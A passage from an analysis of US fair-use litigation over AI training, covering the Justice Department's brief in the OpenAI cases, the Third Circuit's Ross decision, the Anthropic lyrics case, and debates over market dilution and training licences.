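Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, objected to Chhabria on factual grounds in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The group wrote that the evidence so far suggested AI tends to enhance human work rather than replace it. Later studies of freelance writing and stock images make that claim harder to defend for those markets.

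### The Justice Department's brief

On 1 September 2026 the federal government sided with OpenAI in the lawsuits by the New York Times and others against it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) begins with the national interest in a strong AI industry. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026), the department urged the court to hold that training language models on copyrighted writing is fair use, and warned that ruling otherwise would distort copyright law and weaken national security.

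The department called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed", "even putting aside the fact that human beings use LLMs to create". Here it seems to allude to a separate objection: if a novelist writes with the help of a model, the competition comes partly from a human author, and copyright does not normally protect one author from competition by another.

Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the brief is only advisory and appears to be the government's first in the lawsuits over AI training. Chhabria had already answered the argument about national security. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology, since companies that expect to earn billions of dollars can pay for licences.

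The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the department was defending training on its own, apart from the use of models to generate output. If a judge also separates the two, Newton-Rex can no longer connect the copying to the competition, and his argument depends on that connection.

The Copyright Office and the Justice Department disagree about whether dilution should count. The department's brief is newer and represents the United States' position in court, while the office specialises in copyright. The judge in the OpenAI litigation does not have to follow either.

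### The Ross appeal

Four weeks after the Justice Department's brief, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling against Ross, the legal research start-up. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross used headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to court decisions on its Westlaw service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from court decisions. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Ross trained its search tool on the memos. When a lawyer entered a question, the tool returned passages from court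 decisions, which are not copyrighted.

So Ross lost although its tool did not show the protected headnotes to customers, which is why the decision gives Newton-Rex some support.

But the case involved one company competing with one product, not a flood of new works. Ross compared itself to Westlaw in advertisements, and some law firms switched. Ross's tool was not generative AI, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

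Advocates on both sides see the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* as important. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects that the court did fair use a disservice. The decision binds trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York and California, where the largest cases against AI developers are pending.

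### Cases still waiting for a ruling

A California case about song lyrics could produce the next ruling on competition from AI output. Universal Music and other publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 and argue that Claude can produce competing work. Judge Eumi Lee heard the fair use arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

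At that hearing Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. Her questions suggest that she may treat near-copies of lyrics differently from new songs. If so, she could rule against Anthropic on some output without accepting the dilution argument.

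The largest test is *In re OpenAI* in Manhattan, which combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors, newspapers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment in September 2026. On 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs from people and groups outside the case, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither side. Stein had not ruled by early December.

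The plaintiffs in New York have avoided one of the mistakes made in the Kadrey case by arguing dilution, which *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) calls a "novel theory of harm". They also include newspapers, whose market Chhabria thought especially vulnerable.

They may still need good sales evidence. Stein has to follow the federal appeals court in New York, which in 2024 ruled against the Internet Archive for lending free digital copies of books. That court inferred market harm without sales figures, because it was "self-evident" that people might download a free copy instead of buying one.

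The Kadrey plaintiffs asked Chhabria to make a similar inference, and he refused. He would have had to assume that people could and would use Llama to write competing books, that readers would buy them instead of books by humans, and the plaintiffs' books in particular, and that training on copyrighted work had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. Stein can disagree with Chhabria, but without evidence he would have to make much the same assumptions about OpenAI's models.

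## Does competition from works that copy nothing count as harm under copyright law?

Lawyers disagree about this as sharply as Judges Alsup and Chhabria did. According to Kang, at least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs in the OpenAI litigation discuss market dilution. OpenAI (2026) argues in its motion that dilution is not "legally cognizable", meaning that a court cannot count it as harm. Most critics attack the theory as the Copyright Office and Chhabria stated it, but Newton-Rex's argument depends on the same premise.

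Some of the objections would defeat that premise outright. If copyright law counts only losses that come from copied expression, or if judges must ignore what people do with a finished model, the dilution argument fails regardless of the evidence about lost sales. Other objections would only limit the argument to certain works or make it harder to prove.

### Copyright protects expression, not a genre

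The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, uses Julia Quinn's Bridgerton romances as its example. Suppose a developer trains a model on a Bridgerton novel and millions of other works, and a customer uses the model to write a romance that copies nothing of Quinn's. Some readers might buy that romance instead of Bridgerton. EFF argues in *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, an article Techdirt reprinted, that even if Quinn loses sales this way, the loss does not weigh against fair use. In its OpenAI brief, which Kang quotes, EFF wrote that Quinn "has no right under copyright law to prevent these competing books".

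Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" in its brief. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), a series from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opens with a part titled "Competition Is Not Infringement".

EFF's best precedent is a 2015 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, whose decisions bind Judge Stein. Google had scanned a huge number of books so that people could search them and read short snippets. The court accepted that someone who found a fact in a snippet might no longer need the book, but it did not count any lost sale as harm, because copyright does not protect facts. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from the lyrics case against Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to songs. Under that reasoning, a judge may count the harm from a rap version of the same lyrics, but not from a new song with a similar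 love story or musical style.

Defenders of dilution rely on the wording of the fourth factor, which refers to the effect on a work's "potential market" or "value" and does not say that the effect must come from an infringing work. Charlesworth, in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, argues that a model's output can be evidence of market harm even when it infringes nothing. The Bridgerton example also conflates two questions. Quinn cannot stop a rival from publishing a romance, and a rival who copied nothing needs no defence, but the lawsuits are about whether the company that copied her novel has one.

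The wording alone can't settle the question, because courts already ignore some real losses. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* points out that, in 1994, the Supreme Court said a parody can kill demand for the original without causing harm that counts under copyright law. But a parody does this by making people think less of the original, while an AI romance gives readers something else to buy. It replaces the older book as a pirated copy might, yet uses nothing that the book's author owns. Neither the parody precedent nor the ruling on Google's snippets quite fits that situation, although the Google ruling comes close.

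Charlesworth's reply also covers less than Newton-Rex needs. She would count output as harm if it is "recognizably derived from" a particular creator's work, including imitations of a distinctive style. That would help Kelly McKernan, whose name users typed into prompts, but not a composer of background music who loses work to thousands of new tracks that don't resemble any particular composer's.

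If EFF is right, dilution fails as a legal argument no matter how large the losses are. Newton-Rex would then have to rely on harm from near-copies or lost licensing fees.

### Training and what users do later

EFF also argues that judges should consider copying during training separately from what people later make with the model. In the lyrics case, it says the disputed use is Anthropic's copying of lyrics to build a general-purpose tool, but the music publishers "jump ahead" to songs that other people might write with it. EFF and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, make a similar objection in another case (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, 2026).

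EFF relies on the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling in favour of Sony, which sold home video recorders. Film studios had predicted disaster, but a video rental market developed instead. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers copied books and songs to build their models, whereas Sony did not copy films to build its recorders.

Both sides also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* ruling. In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith for one-time use of her portrait of the musician Prince as an artist's reference. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of pictures from it. When Prince died in 2016, the publisher Condé Nast put a different picture from the series on a magazine cover and paid Warhol's foundation but not Goldsmith. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, because the foundation had licensed the picture commercially for much the same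 purpose as her photograph.

EFF stresses that the Court told judges to examine "the specific use alleged to be infringing", which EFF takes to mean training alone. Charlesworth focuses on the shared commercial purpose, and on her reading a company that copies novels to build a machine that writes novels looks more like Warhol's foundation than like a search engine. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity combined *Warhol* with market dilution in a brief for the Ross appeal.

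*Warhol* is less useful to creators on the fourth factor because the Court did not decide it. Warhol's picture also used Goldsmith's photograph, so the case gives little guidance on competition from works that use nothing of the original.

It is possible to reject the dilution argument without treating training and output as completely separate. The Justice Department wants them kept separate, but Sag, who agrees with most of its filing, finds that part "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them, and he thinks it would be artificial to ignore that output when judging the training. His example involves infringing output, though, and he still rejects dilution. The appeals court in the Ross case also considered the rival product that Ross had built with its copies.

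Newton-Rex's argument would fail if judges considered training completely separately from the model's output. If they follow Sag instead, they can consider the output, but they still have to decide whether competition from output that copies nothing should count as harm.

### Can one author claim a collective loss?

In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag, who formally supports neither side, calls dilution a "losing theory". He objects that it is speculation about a collective harm, which "sits oddly with a copyright regime focused on individual rights" in particular works. He also expects it to be impossible to prove.

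Sag notes that any one item usually has a microscopic influence on a model. If a developer removed Quinn's novel from a collection of millions, the model would probably write romances about as well as before, and she would face the same competition. So copying her book alone does her almost no harm. The harm comes only from copying a great many books, most of which belong to other people.

Creators have a good answer to this in EFF's own account of the law. Judges applying the fourth factor ask what would happen if the conduct became "unrestricted and widespread", because a single copy often does little damage. Quinn can therefore point to the copying of romances in general, but she must still show that the resulting competition hurts the market for her own book.

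She might struggle to do that. EFF doubts that Bridgerton fans will buy random romances instead of books by an author they love, and Chhabria expected well-known authors to lose little. Buyers of stock images probably care less about who made them, and those losses are easier to measure. According to Kang, labour unions in the creative industries told the OpenAI court that an early OpenAI employee had predicted genre novelists would worry more "about us substituting for them on Amazon" as the models improved. The prediction shows that the company could foresee the competition, but it does not measure the damage.

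This objection would probably defeat a market-dilution claim by a famous novelist with steady sales, but not necessarily one by a photo agency that could trace a fall in sales to AI images.

### Sag's middle position

Sag does accept that some competition from works without copied expression might count as harm. He calls it "indirect expressive substitution", which occurs when someone uses information from a particular source to make a direct substitute for that source. For example, a newspaper might spend months investigating a hospital, and a chatbot could then use its article to give readers a full account in new words, leaving them no reason to visit the newspaper's site. Sag thinks a court could weigh this loss because it weakens the incentive to produce the original reporting.

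His proposal conflicts somewhat with the Google ruling, in which the court refused to count sales that were lost because readers had obtained facts. Unlike dilution, the proposal also requires an identifiable source and a substitute for that source. The New York Times might meet that test with some of its articles. Newton-Rex's example of production music would usually fail it, because a new backing track competes with a whole catalogue.

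### How much does a transformative purpose excuse?

The law professor Edward Lee argues that training is transformative because developers copy works for a new purpose, to create and improve AI. He thinks it is more transformative when people can use the model to make new, non-infringing works. Lee therefore sees the output that Newton-Rex considers the harm as part of the benefit.

Charlesworth denies that training is transformative. She argues that Google had to copy a book to make it searchable, so its copying had a clear link to its purpose, while AI companies copy millions of works indiscriminately. The Copyright Alliance takes the same view in its OpenAI brief but adds that even a transformative purpose would not settle the case.

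That second point matters more for Newton-Rex, who has not tried to show that training isn't transformative. Lee himself accepts that judges must still weigh market harm, and Chhabria thought dilution could outweigh even a highly transformative purpose. Some uses are also less transformative than others. R Street Institute reports that the appeals court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". So creators must prove more harm when the purpose is transformative, but they can still argue dilution.

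In *New Paper* (2026), a ChatGPT Is Eating the World post about his latest article, Lee makes the more radical objection that counting dilution as harm would violate both the Copyright Clause of the Constitution and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Copyright Clause lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in "their respective Writings", and a romance that copies nothing from Quinn is not her writing. Lee also objects to using fair use, which exists partly to protect speech, to penalise lawful new works.

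A supporter of dilution could reply that the new romance stays on sale, its author owes Quinn nothing, and only the developer pays, for copying Quinn's book. Lee could answer that the developer still loses its defence because of what other people lawfully wrote. If he is right, the dilution argument fails completely, and Congress might not be able to adopt it by statute, because Congress is bound by the same Constitution.

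### Would the rule spread beyond AI?

Kang recounts that Authors Alliance told the OpenAI court that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". In its earlier article, Authors Alliance gave examples of copying that people now take for granted, such as fan fiction and sketches of artworks still in copyright. It fears that, because of dilution, many uses that used to be fair could stop being so. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, name researchers, journalists and people with disabilities among those with a stake in the outcome.

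Sag describes the Justice Department's example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. She later published books that competed with his. The department suggested that if dilution counts as harm, Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

The example is better than the usual comparison with human learning because Didion actually made copies. But Chhabria's point about scale applies to both, since one writer, however good, cannot flood the market for literature. He wrote that no other use had anything near the potential of AI training to do so. If other judges keep that limit, market dilution won't count against Didion or fan-fiction writers.

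It is less clear where the limit would fall. A small company might train a model that writes a few hundred novels a year, and a judge would have to decide whether that floods the market. EFF prefers to leave such decisions to Congress. It points out that portrait painters once feared the camera, yet portrait painting revived and photographs gave painters a new way to sell reproductions of their work. Charlesworth also wants Congress to decide, but she draws the opposite conclusion about what judges should do in the meantime, because she thinks a broad exemption for AI companies is the change that needs legislation.

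The risk that the rule will spread is a reason to define dilution narrowly, but it would not by itself defeat a claim against a company whose model produces millions of works.

### Lost licensing fees

If the dilution argument fails, creators can still argue that AI companies should have paid them for permission to train. They can make this claim without proving that any customer bought an AI work instead of theirs.

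Critics call the argument circular. Whenever someone copies a work without paying, the owner can say that she lost a fee. If judges always counted that fee as market harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. But she is entitled to the fee only if the copying was not fair use, which is what the judge must decide. EFF notes that the Supreme Court warned about this circularity in 2021.

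Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about dilution, but both declined to count lost licensing fees as harm. Alsup held that the market for training licences "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Chhabria called the existence of such a market "irrelevant" because the authors had no legal right to monopolise it.

Rights holders have a better precedent in a 1994 New York case, in which scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their research. Publishers already sold licences for such copying through a central agency, and the appeals court counted the lost fees as harm. Charlesworth argues that the market for AI training licences is developing in the same way, and that the statute's reference to a "potential market" covers markets that are still new.

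Sag replies that copyright owners cannot control the market for transformative uses. If training is transformative, lost licensing fees probably do not count as harm, even if many companies have paid for licenses. The Texaco ruling would help Newton-Rex much more if it isn't. A claim for lost fees therefore depends heavily on the first fair use factor, and Newton-Rex would need something like Charlesworth's argument that training is not transformative.

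Sag accepts one claim about lost payments. If a developer took books from a pirate site when it could reasonably have bought them, he thinks the lost purchases may count under the fourth factor. He leaves it to the court to decide whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a realistic alternative. But a developer might need only one copy of each title, so these purchases would bring an author far less than a share of the model's revenue.

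### Can AI companies license what they need?

Sag also argues that licensing everything in a training collection taken from the whole internet is "literally impossible". The collection is enormously valuable, but each item adds very little. If one web page were worth a tenth of a cent to a developer, and finding and paying its owner cost a dollar, the developer would spend a thousand times what the permission is worth.

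People sometimes point to ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, as proof that licensing works on a large scale. Sag replies that paying a few million people is very different from paying hundreds of millions or even billions. EFF adds that Common Crawl holds more than 9.5 petabytes of web data, much of it over a decade old, which would make many of the owners hard to trace.

Newton-Rex cites reported deals and the companies that Fairly Trained has certified as evidence that licensing is workable. More deals have followed since his TED talk. Charlesworth's article lists OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. The Copyright Alliance cites newer ones, including Amazon's deal with the New York Times in May 2025. Newton-Rex's former employer, Stability AI, announced partnerships with Universal Music in October 2025 and Warner Music a month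 later.

AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild (2026), which represent publishers and writers, cite a forecast that the market for AI training datasets will grow from $2.62 billion in 2024 to $18.47 billion by 2034. The forecast covers datasets in general, so it does not measure how much money reaches authors.

These deals show that AI companies can license large, well-organised catalogues, but not that anyone could license the whole web. Sag says the publicised agreements cover only a tiny fraction of the data that leading models need. He also sees many of them as payments for access to valuable material, which a company might make even if it did not need permission to train.

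The two sides are partly talking about different products. A music generator can be trained on the catalogues of a few record labels, and Stable Audio was trained on licensed music. A general chatbot draws on far more sources, and a company that could not license them all would have to train on less data. Newton-Rex expects licensed models to be just as capable, but a successful music generator is weak evidence that licensed chatbots would be.

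Licensing could also affect competition between AI companies. The Justice Department warns in its filing for the United States (2026) that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees. According to Kang, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, told the same court that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

Even if Sag is right about the whole web, his point mostly narrows the claim for lost fees rather than defeating it. A blogger whom no developer could have found has probably lost no fee, but a record label that already sells training licences can show that a market and a price exist. The label still has to persuade a judge that the law entitles it to those fees.
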